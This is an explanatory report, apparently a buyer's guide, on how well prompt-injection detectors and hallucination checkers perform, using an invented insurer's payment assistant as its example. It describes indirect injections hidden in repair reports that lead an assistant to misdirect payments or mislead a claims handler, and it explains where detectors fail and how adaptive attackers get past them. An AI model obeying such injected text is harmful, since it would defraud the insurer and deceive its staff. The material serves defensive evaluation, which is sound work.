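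None of these rates predicts what the insurer would see in daily use. Most of its staff ask about burst pipes, and their questions look nothing like the stress set. Questions from a team that handles cyber insurance would resemble it much more closely, because customers there describe phishing emails and paste in the text.

ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of attacks on the ordinary test, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9%. Lowering ProtectAI's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised its catch rate to 91.3%, but also raised the share of the hard harmless set that it flagged from 22% to 32%. ProtectAI's detector looks like the better of the two at either setting.

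### When Benchmarks Lie: testing on unfamiliar data

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests how well detectors handle attacks from sources they weren't trained on. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study uses 105,000 samples from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious, and mainly examines activation probes on Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers usually shuffle all the datasets together, train on most of the data and test on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets except one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The second method is closer to a buyer's position, since no vendor has trained on the buyer's own traffic.

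The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Its chance of ranking a harmless item above an attack was therefore 22 times as high in the second test, at 8.8% rather than 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified a sample's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe that recognises one of these can label its samples correctly without detecting attacks. For example, the staff emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, are a standard research collection, and a probe can learn to label anything laid out like one of them as harmless. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

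Fomin then compared the probe with three other detectors at their normal settings. The probe's results come from leave-one-dataset-out testing:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | LLM judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
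| Injections in an agent's tool responses caught | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Attempts to extract a secret caught | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Attacks from mixed datasets caught | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| Harmless text flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the harmful requests, which it was trained to detect, but only about a quarter of the indirect injections. It would be the wrong choice for an insurer that wants to protect a payment tool from injections.

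The probe seems to have the highest catch rates in most of the table, but it also flagged 17 times as much harmless text as Prompt Guard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until both detectors flagged 0.4% of harmless text, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections against Prompt Guard 2's 37.3%, 20.4% of jailbreaks against 48.5%, and 11.5% of extraction attempts against 100%. The paper's summary says that probes lead on indirect attacks at equal false-positive rates, but its figures show that this is true against Llama Guard and the judge, not against Prompt Guard 2. Attacks are rare in most live traffic, so the comparison at 0.4% is probably the one that matters to a buyer.

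The 99.2% figure should also be treated cautiously because it comes from a single dataset, and when Fomin built the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model, it caught none of the attacks in that dataset.

The judge's figures depended heavily on its prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 texts:

| What the prompt did | Indirect injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
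|---|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Named indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Gave three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Cast the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last prompt made the judge flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, too many for use on an inbox. A fifth prompt told the model to reason before answering, and on attack texts it ran out of space before reaching a verdict every time. Fomin tested only this one judge, a small model from 2024. A current model's results might well vary less between prompts, but a vendor that quotes a catch rate for an LLM judge should also have to show the prompt.

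### Why one detector scores both 86% and 8%

ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test and 8.0% of indirect injections in Fomin's. It flagged 4.2% of harmless text in Fomin's test and about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts in Shire and Kim's (inferred from its F1 and catch rate). It was about equally strict in both tests, so a difference in thresholds does not explain the gap in catch rates.

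The two studies tested different attacks. In Shire and Kim's collection, about four-fifths of attacks openly try to override instructions, set up a false context, assign a role or extract protected information. Only 10% sit inside tool calls or tool responses. Fomin's 8.0% catch rate is for instructions hidden in material such as emails, tables and code. Fomin's results on more direct attacks are much closer to Shire and Kim's. The detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. It caught none of the plainly harmful requests, which are not injections.

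Liu's study suggests why the text around an attack matters so much. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo, a simulation of office, travel and banking work, with no attacker present, so that all the outputs were certain to be harmless. At its default threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged 30% of them. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible suspicion score to a message confirming a password change. Liu then added attacks and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs. ProtectAI's detector then caught 0.5% of the injections.

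PIGuard is the clearest case. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 95% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand full examples from BIPIA, but not the attacks in Liu's test. The training data also included 53 of 62 attack instructions from a third collection, but as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

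The best detector in Liu's study, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions. Liu checked five public training datasets and found none of the test attacks in them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 82% of injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a customer-service simulation. On BIPIA it caught only 38%.

Prompt Guard 2 caught far fewer of Shire and Kim's attacks than ProtectAI's detector did, but it ranked higher on AgentDojo, where it caught 69% of the injections. The insurer could reasonably use one detector on what its claims handlers type and a different one on what builders send in. Liu tested with simulated tools, and real repair reports are messier, so the figures themselves may not apply to the insurer.

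### Attackers who adapt, and limits on what they can do

All the catch rates above come from fixed collections of attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that such tests overstate protection because a fixed prompt never changes in response to the defence, whereas a real attacker can see what happened and try again. An attacker gains from repetition even without learning anything. If a detector catches 80% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Attackers who adapt to a defence beat most published defences, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites success rates above 90% against twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

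Detectors are still useful. Many attackers will reuse attacks already in circulation, and the better detectors catch most of those. A detector also warns the insurer that someone is attacking. In the example with an 80% catch rate, the first attempt succeeds unnoticed one time in five, and in the other four cases the insurer gets an alert before any money moves. If it freezes the claim at the first alert, the attacker's chance of success stays at 20%, however many further attempts they had planned. They can start again under another name, but that takes effort and leaves more evidence.

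Limits on tools and permissions have to contain the attacks that the detector misses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine set-ups for keeping a model from revealing secrets, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used the application's own code to check each reply before the user received it, and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Code can check for a known secret more easily than it can recognise a fraudulent claim, so code checks are unlikely to have a perfect record in other uses. But an injection cannot override a rule in ordinary code, because the code does not follow instructions in the text it checks.

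For the insurer's payment tool, such rules could be:

- **No free choice of account.** The tool accepts a claim number and an amount. Code looks up the account in a record that neither the assistant nor the claimant can edit.
- **A ceiling for each claim.** The tool refuses to pay more than the approved bill minus the excess, which for the burst pipe is £2,700.
- **One payment per bill.** A repeated request fails, whether an attacker or a software fault caused it.
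- **Separate reading and paying.** One component reads the builder's report and can pass on only a date and a total. The component that proposes payments never receives the report's text.

The last rule is what Liu calls a system-level defence, which keeps untrusted data away from the part of an agent that plans its actions. Liu recommends combining detectors with such defences. The rules can also block useful information. An assistant that receives only a date and a total will miss any discount the builder has offered.

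They also don't stop some attacks. A dishonest builder whose account the insurer has already verified can still inflate a bill before anyone approves it. An injection can also do harm without calling a tool, by leading the assistant to tell the handler that a pipe burst when the report describes years of slow leakage. No payment rule will catch that, so the insurer depends on its detector or on a handler who reads the report.

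## How many false alarms can a system bear?

The number of false alarms the insurer can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are and what happens after a flag. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, but one that freezes a claim can leave a customer without a plumber.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a large insurer's assistants handle a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) Its detector catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, so each day it flags 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 requests. Its precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is about 0.9%.

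If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the general formula is:

precision = π × catch rate ÷ (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to see as odds:

real attacks ÷ false alarms = (catch rate ÷ FPR) × (attacks ÷ harmless requests)

The first factor on the right describes the detector and the second describes the traffic. This detector multiplies the odds by 90, but they start at 1 to 9,999. A second detector, which catches 65.3% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, multiplies them by 653. It catches 65 attacks a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 6%. The second detector misses 25 more attacks a day than the first and interrupts 9,000 fewer legitimate requests.

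The problem is older than language models. Erbacher (2022) notes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher thinks the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

Most benchmarks contain so many attacks that they hide the problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They also tested detectors that judge a finished session from its record of tool calls. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult,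 so a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless traffic. Shire and Kim make a similar calculation for their DeBERTa detector, which has an F1 of 0.988. Its precision falls from 89% with nine harmless prompts per attack to 7% with 999.

The share of bad traffic also depends on what the guardrail is meant to detect. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious user queries, a much broader class than injections, at roughly 8% of real traffic. At that share, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% FPR would have 89% precision.

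An organisation can also raise the share of alarms that are real attacks by checking fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. If all 100 attacks target the payment tool, and only 10,000 requests a day lead to a payment, the first detector would catch 90 attacks with 99 false alarms instead of 9,999. The insurer would then have no check on injections that mislead a handler without proposing a payment.

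### False alarms add up

One request can involve many checks. If each has an FPR of p and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N checks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a detector reads a repair report in ten segments, an FPR of 1% per segment becomes about 10% for the whole report. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates this for a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows, where 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. Errors in neighbouring windows are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a buyer still needs to ask whether a vendor's FPR is per segment or per document.

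Agents have the same problem because one task can need several tool calls. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs in Liu's AgentDojo test. If each flag stopped the task, 69% of tasks would fail with no attacker present.

Running several detectors on the same text also adds false alarms. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, a combined detector's false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors flagged different harmless texts. Using separate detectors for handlers' messages and builders' reports avoids this increase, because each text passes through only one detector.

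### What detectors catch at a low false-positive rate

Jacob and colleagues published *PromptShield* in January 2025 to test detectors at the low FPRs that live use requires. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples to make their own detector, also called PromptShield. They compared it with existing detectors on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, setting each detector's threshold to give the same FPR.

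The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 2.9%. To bring the FPR down to about 1%, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and the catch rate fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at the same FPR in its own tests. The table applies the results to a million requests with 100 attacks:

| FPR | Prompt Guard's catch rate | PromptShield's catch rate | False alarms a day | False alarms per attack PromptShield catches |
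|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 94.8% | 10,000 | 105 |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% | 5,000 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 65.3% | 1,000 | 15 |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 47.5% | 500 | 11 |

AUROC was a poor guide to these results. Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, another small detector (0.874 versus 0.765), yet InjecGuard caught more attacks at an FPR of 1% (20.4%). Model size mattered more. A small encoder classifier that Jacob and colleagues trained on their data caught 43.2% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 31.5% at 0.1%, well below the larger model's rates.

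PromptShield had an advantage over the other detectors because many test attacks used the same four strategies as its training attacks, with different wording. Jacob and colleagues also concede that they should not have set thresholds on the test data, although they did this for every detector. They left out tool calls, so the 65.3% is weak evidence about an assistant that makes payments.

In Liu's later study, the best detector did well in both agent simulations at a false-positive rate of 1%, but another, Prismor, caught 72% of injections in AgentDojo and only 15% in the customer-service simulation. False-positive rates were more consistent across the two simulations than catch rates, so a buyer can learn more from a detector's false alarms on similar tool outputs than from its catch rate.

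Some detectors fail almost completely at a low FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that, on a test set full of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, LLM Guard caught no injections at an FPR of 1% and only 0.3% of them at an FPR of 5%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a content-moderation model that reasons before its verdict and gives 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. That leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold, and at an FPR of 1% the model keeps only about a tenth of its catch rate.

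The lowest FPR in any of these tests is 0.05%. The insurer would need a detector that catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be real attacks.

### Unsupported answers are much more common

Hallucinations usually pose the opposite problem. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 9.3% of which contain something the sources do not support, and a groundedness checker catches 80% of those answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

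| | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 930 | 744 | 186 |
| Supported answers | 9,070 | 907 | 8,163 |

A flag from this checker multiplies the odds of a real problem by only 8, compared with 653 for the stricter injection detector, but its precision is 45% rather than 6% because unsupported answers are much more common than injections. It also misses more often, and 2.2% of the answers it passes are still unsupported, so staff cannot treat a pass as proof. Because it flags one in ten good answers, the insurer would do better to have the model try again, or to show the handler a warning, than to block every flagged answer.

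Some hallucinations are rare, however. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for invented citations, estimates that 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2% of references were invented.

### What each action costs

A calibrated score is one that works as a probability. Of all the requests that score 0.1, one in ten really is an attack. Call this probability p, and suppose the only choices are to allow a request or block it. If a missed attack costs M, allowing the request costs p × M on average. If blocking an honest request costs F, blocking costs (1 − p) × F on average. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

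p > F ÷ (F + M)

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) credits this rule to Elkan. If a missed attack costs the insurer £2,700 and a wrongly blocked claim costs £300 in delay and complaints, the insurer should block a request when the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. In the first example, 0.9% or 6% of flags were real attacks, depending on the detector, so blocking every flagged request would cost more than the attacks it stopped. Even at the stricter setting, the insurer would spend £300,000 a day on false alarms to save £176,000.

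The costs differ for other actions. Suppose a person can check a request for £15 and always gets it right. Suppose the system can also flag a request but let it continue, and that reading the flag later costs 50p and allows the insurer to recover one stolen payment in ten.

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | £2,700 × p | below 0.2% |
| Flag and let through | £0.50 + £2,430 × p | 0.2% to 0.6% |
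| Send to a person | £15 | 0.6% to 95% |
| Block | £300 × (1 − p) | above 95% |

Human review is the best choice over most of the range because its burden is small compared with the harm from either mistake. Once review is available, the threshold for automatic blocking rises from 10% to 95%. A single threshold for all these actions would therefore either block far too many requests or record far too few.

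These costs also help to choose an FPR. If people reviewed everything PromptShield flagged, the daily saving after paying for the reviews would be about £105,000 at an FPR of 1%, £161,000 at 0.5%, £160,000 at 0.1% and £120,000 at 0.05%. The savings at 0.5% and 0.1% are almost equal, but 0.5% requires about 5,100 reviews a day and 0.1% about 1,100, so the insurer should choose 0.1%. Real reviewers also make mistakes and get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tries to allow for this when choosing a threshold, but it uses language models in place of human reviewers.

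### Why a score is rarely a probability

The cost rule needs a probability that holds in live traffic, which detectors seldom provide. Suppose half of a detector's training examples were attacks, and it gives a request a score of 0.9. If the score is perfectly calibrated for that mix, the odds that the request is an attack are 9 to 1, but only where attacks and harmless requests are equally common. With 9,999 harmless requests for each attack, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. The score would have to be above 0.999 to reach the 10% at which blocking is worthwhile without reviewers. Kumar and Sahaym's filter for poisoned documents had this problem. They calibrated it on data in which 34% of the documents were bad, then used it where the share ranged from 9% to 75%.

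Correcting for the share of attacks does not help with attacks that the detector scores as harmless. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set three detectors to an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts, then tested them on other kinds of attack. For every kind, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, so lowering the threshold a little would not catch them. The usual measure of calibration can hide this problem because harmless texts dominate the average. On one set of injections hidden in documents, a Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.06 overall, which looks good, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

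Standard recalibration only rescales the scores, so it cannot change which requests score higher than others. When Shire and Kim tried it on DeBERTa, the calibration error halved, but the detector still flagged 38% of the hard harmless prompts. The best threshold also varied widely between training runs.

LLM judges often give coarse scores as well. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, for the probability that each of thousands of emails was phishing, and it gave only 11 different values. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 1% gave 4%. Ranking each email against 2,000 legitimate ones reduced the FPR to 0.8%, but also reduced the catch rate from 94% to 88%. With GPT-4o, the same method reduced the catch rate from 89% to 56%.

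The insurer should therefore choose its thresholds by counting what happens on its own data, instead of putting a raw score into the cost formula. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), for example, a fixed break-even rule sent every ticket to a person in seven set-ups that used prompted language models. Thresholds chosen from data reduced the estimated cost for all four trained classifiers.

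### How much test data a claim needs

Supporting a vendor's claim that its detector has an FPR below 0.1%, at 95% confidence, takes a test on about 3,000 independent harmless items with no false alarms. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in that many items would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If the test produces one false alarm, the number of items needed rises to about 4,700. With no false alarms, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed rate, so a claim of 1% needs 300 items and a claim of 0.01% needs 30,000.

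Many published tests are too small for claims like these. The best detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which shows only that its FPR is probably below 0.4%. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision could be as low as 77%, compared with 100% in the test. *PVDetector* (2026) set its thresholds for an FPR of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, but even zero false alarms in 100 queries would support only a claim that the FPR is below 3%. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples to set a threshold, because with 100 the FPR varied too much from one sample to another.

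Catch rates are uncertain too. If a detector catches 90 of 100 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 83% to 94% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The lower end is just above the 82% that the insurer needs. If the detector catches 85, the interval is 77% to 91%, and the insurer cannot be confident that it is good enough. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%.

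These calculations assume that the test items are independent and resemble live traffic. A thousand variations on one repair report provide much less information than a thousand different reports. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold to give an FPR of 1% on one collection of legitimate emails, their trained classifier flagged 2.1% of another. The insurer's 3,000 harmless items should therefore come from its own claims and include customers' reports of phishing and builders' invoices with payment instructions.

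## How do groundedness checkers work, and how many hallucinations do they catch?

The insurer's imaginary checker caught 744 of 930 unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Some real checkers match that catch rate in public tests, but they tend to flag two or three times as many supported answers. Some checkers show the claims handler which words are doubtful, while others return only a score for the whole answer.

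### One answer, four methods

Suppose a handler asks what a customer can claim after a pipe bursts. The assistant retrieves this policy text: "We pay for damage by water that escapes suddenly from a burst pipe. You pay the first £500 of each claim." It answers: "The policy covers the water damage, with an excess of £500. It also pays for a hotel during the repairs." The policy text supports the first sentence of the answer, even though it doesn't use the word "excess". Nothing in the text supports the second sentence, about the hotel.

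**Claims and entailment.** One method breaks the answer into single claims: the policy covers the water damage, the excess is £500, and the policy pays for a hotel. A natural language inference (NLI) model then decides whether the source entails each claim, contradicts it or does neither. Here the policy text entails the first two claims but neither entails nor contradicts the third. If the answer had put the excess at £250, the text would have contradicted it. A groundedness checker normally fails any claim that the source doesn't entail, even if the source doesn't contradict it.

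A general language model can run the same test. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask a model whether the source supports a claim, then compute a score from the probabilities of its two possible replies:

P(support) = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 54% for the hotel claim, the score is 0.1, and the claim fails at their threshold of 0.5. The result also depends on how well the software splits the answer. For example, "It also pays for a hotel" is hard to test without the sentence that explains what "it" is.

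**Token-level encoders.** LettuceDetect, an open-source encoder classifier, takes the policy text, question and answer together and scores each token of the answer. High scores on "pays for a hotel" would let the software highlight those words for the handler. The software can use the highest token score to judge the whole answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) warn in *Grounding Probes* that such detectors depend heavily on wording, so a smoothly phrased invention can get past them. Two of the three developed LettuceDetect, which gives the warning some weight. For example, a false claim that the policy covers "water that escapes slowly from a pipe" might pass because it shares most of its words with the real policy.

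**LLM judges.** An LLM judge receives the same three texts and is told to look for unsupported statements. It can explain its verdict and point to the hotel sentence if prompted to.

**Probes on an observer model.** Earlier hallucination probes used the activations of the model that wrote the answer. That rules out rented closed models, and a company that changes models has to train a new probe. Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate open-weight model, the observer, which never writes anything:

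1. The observer processes the policy text, the question and the finished answer in one pass.
2. Software takes the activations at a layer near the middle of the observer, for the answer's tokens only, and averages them.
3. It rescales the averages and compresses them from several thousand numbers to 512.
4. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the word-frequency injection detector, turns the 512 numbers into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

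Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08, and using a single token instead of the average lowered it by at least 0.07. Without compression, the probe on the largest observer almost memorised its 15,090 training answers, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on those and 0.801 on new ones. Compression raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large coefficients worked about as well. The probe outputs one probability for the whole answer, so the handler would learn that something was wrong but not that it was the hotel.

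### The checks in Bedrock and Azure

Amazon Bedrock scores each answer for relevance as well as grounding. If the handler asks about the excess and the assistant replies that the policy covers burst pipes, the answer is grounded but irrelevant, so its relevance score should be low.

AWS now offers two versions of the check. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. It could mark down a correct statement that the insurer owes £2,700, because the policy and the repair bill contain only the £3,200 and the £500. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and gives more consistent scores to answers that mean the same thing in different words. However, it may send requests to other AWS regions, which matters to a company that has promised to keep customers' data in one place.

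Classic is the default tier, and an update that does not name a tier resets the guardrail to Classic. The two tiers can score the same answer differently, so a routine update could change how many answers Bedrock blocks at the same threshold. AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversations on the Standard tier and tells customers to retest their thresholds when they change tiers.

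A more serious problem is that Bedrock's other checks, including the one for prompt attacks, by default skip any text the developer marks as a grounding source. The builder's repair report is both a source for the answer and the most likely place for an injection, so the developer has to mark it for both kinds of check.

Microsoft's equivalent is part of Azure AI Content Safety. In 2024 Microsoft described it as a custom language model fine-tuned for NLI. Its fast mode returns a yes-or-no verdict. A slower reasoning mode explains what it flagged, but Microsoft says the customer must supply a GPT-4 Turbo deployment to write the explanations. Customers can choose settings for medical or general text, and for summaries or answers to questions. The feature supports only English, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists it as a preview.

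In March 2025, a customer reported that Microsoft's groundedness detection service caught an unsupported text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500 (J C, 2025, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*). This is one user's report, and Microsoft may well have fixed the fault since. But a checker that silently passes every long answer would make the assistant look very good on a dashboard. A buyer can test for this in a few minutes by putting an obvious falsehood into answers of different lengths.

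Neither company's documentation gives a catch rate or false-positive rate for its groundedness check, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from research on other checkers.

### What Rathmayr and colleagues measured

RAGTruth, a public benchmark from 2024, contains almost 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied texts. Human annotators marked the unsupported words. The tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Rathmayr and colleagues tested several checkers on 2,700 of these answers, 34.9% of which contained something unsupported:

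| Checker | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms (older hardware) |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms (different machine) |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 | 119 ms |
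| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large and the 3B probe | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large and the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms |

The times are averages on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, except that MiniCheck ran on a much older card. The judge ran on a separate A100. For the two combinations, Rathmayr and colleagues assumed that both checks run at once on separate cards, so they counted only the slower check's time for each answer. When they tried this on a machine with two A100s, it took a third longer than they had assumed. That would put the larger combination at roughly 260 ms, compared with about 280 ms if its two checks ran one after the other.

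MiniCheck did surprisingly poorly. Neither it nor the small judge did better than ranking the answers by length alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.664. The test may have been unfair to MiniCheck, because Rathmayr and colleagues seem to have given it whole answers without first splitting them into claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues describe MiniCheck as a tool for checking claims.

The probes rank answers better than LettuceDetect-large does, but LettuceDetect-large has a higher F1 at the default threshold. Increasing the observer's size from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters raises the AUROC by only 0.015 and more than triples the time.

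All the AUROCs in the table are somewhat inflated because they pool six generators whose hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%. A checker can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to anything that resembles the weaker models' writing. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of the individual generators instead, the result fell from 0.924 to 0.896 for the best combination and from 0.894 to 0.857 for the 14B probe.

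The insurer will probably choose a model that seldom hallucinates, and the results are worse for such models. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two generators with hallucination rates near 10%, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40. If its precision and catch rate were equal, it would miss about 60% of the unsupported answers, and about 60% of its flags would be wrong. The combination did better, with an F1 of 0.56 to 0.58.

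Much of the fall in F1 is because unsupported answers are rarer. A checker that catches 76% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 13% of the others would have an F1 of 0.76 when 34.9% of answers are unsupported, but 0.50 when only 9.3% are. The rest of the fall probably comes from weaker detection, since the probe's AUROC on these two generators is only 0.81 and 0.82. Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone with a different hallucination rate to set their own threshold, which should recover some of the lost F1.

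To test the probe on generators it had never seen, they removed each generator from the training data in turn, which lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six generators date from 2023, though, and newer ones may make different mistakes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on four more recent open-weight models. On RAGTruth's tasks, a probe called PRISM had an AUROC of 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 with Qwen3 8B. PRISM uses the generating model's own activations, so this is weak evidence about observer probes, but it is a good reason to repeat any test after changing the assistant's model.

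Two engineering details could cause problems for an insurer. The probe handles inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, around 3,000 words, and cuts the excess from the end of longer ones. The answer comes last, so with a long policy the probe would cut off the answer instead of checking it. None of the test inputs was long enough for this to happen. Companies also often run models at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which could make the probe less accurate. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used a different precision from the one in training, the AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

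### Averaging or routing

LettuceDetect-large and the probe make different mistakes. On summaries LettuceDetect-large has an AUROC of 0.746 and the 14B probe 0.838, while on prose written from structured data LettuceDetect-large is slightly ahead. Rathmayr and colleagues combined them with a weighted average:

combined score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect's score + 0.55 × the probe's score

If LettuceDetect scores the hotel answer at 0.9 and the probe scores it at 0.6, the combined score is 0.735. The weights were chosen on the test data, but this made almost no difference to the ranking. Equal weights give the same AUROC to three decimal places, although the F1 drops from 0.820 to 0.804.

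They also tried routing, which sends only the uncertain answers to the probe and replaces their first score with the probe's. Routing raised the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect-large alone, compared with 0.060 for the best average, and it reduced the F1 by 0.026 to 0.042 even at the best threshold. Answers that stop at the first check mostly have scores near zero, while the probe's scores are spread across the middle of the scale, so no single threshold suits both groups. The comparison is slightly uneven because the routing version also used simple measures of word overlap.

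Routing uses less computing than averaging, which runs both checks on every answer. In the larger set of samples used to measure this, about 54% of answers never needed the probe. But for an insurer with a few thousand answers a day, averaging looks like the better choice.

### TRIVIA+: artificial and natural hallucinations

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a harder benchmark built at Amazon. It has 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from encyclopedia articles, web pages and medical documents. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000.

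To collect enough hallucinations, the study used only questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared very little wording with the reference answer. The 35% share of unfaithful answers therefore doesn't show how often models hallucinate in normal use.

Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was contradicted or not mentioned. In the first round, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, then another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least accurate annotators and had three people label each remaining sample. Using several people per sample was slow and expensive, but even after training, an individual annotator was right only about 77% of the time, while two who agreed were right 89% of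 the time. If trained annotators make this many mistakes, a claims handler with a queue of customers will miss some unfaithful answers too.

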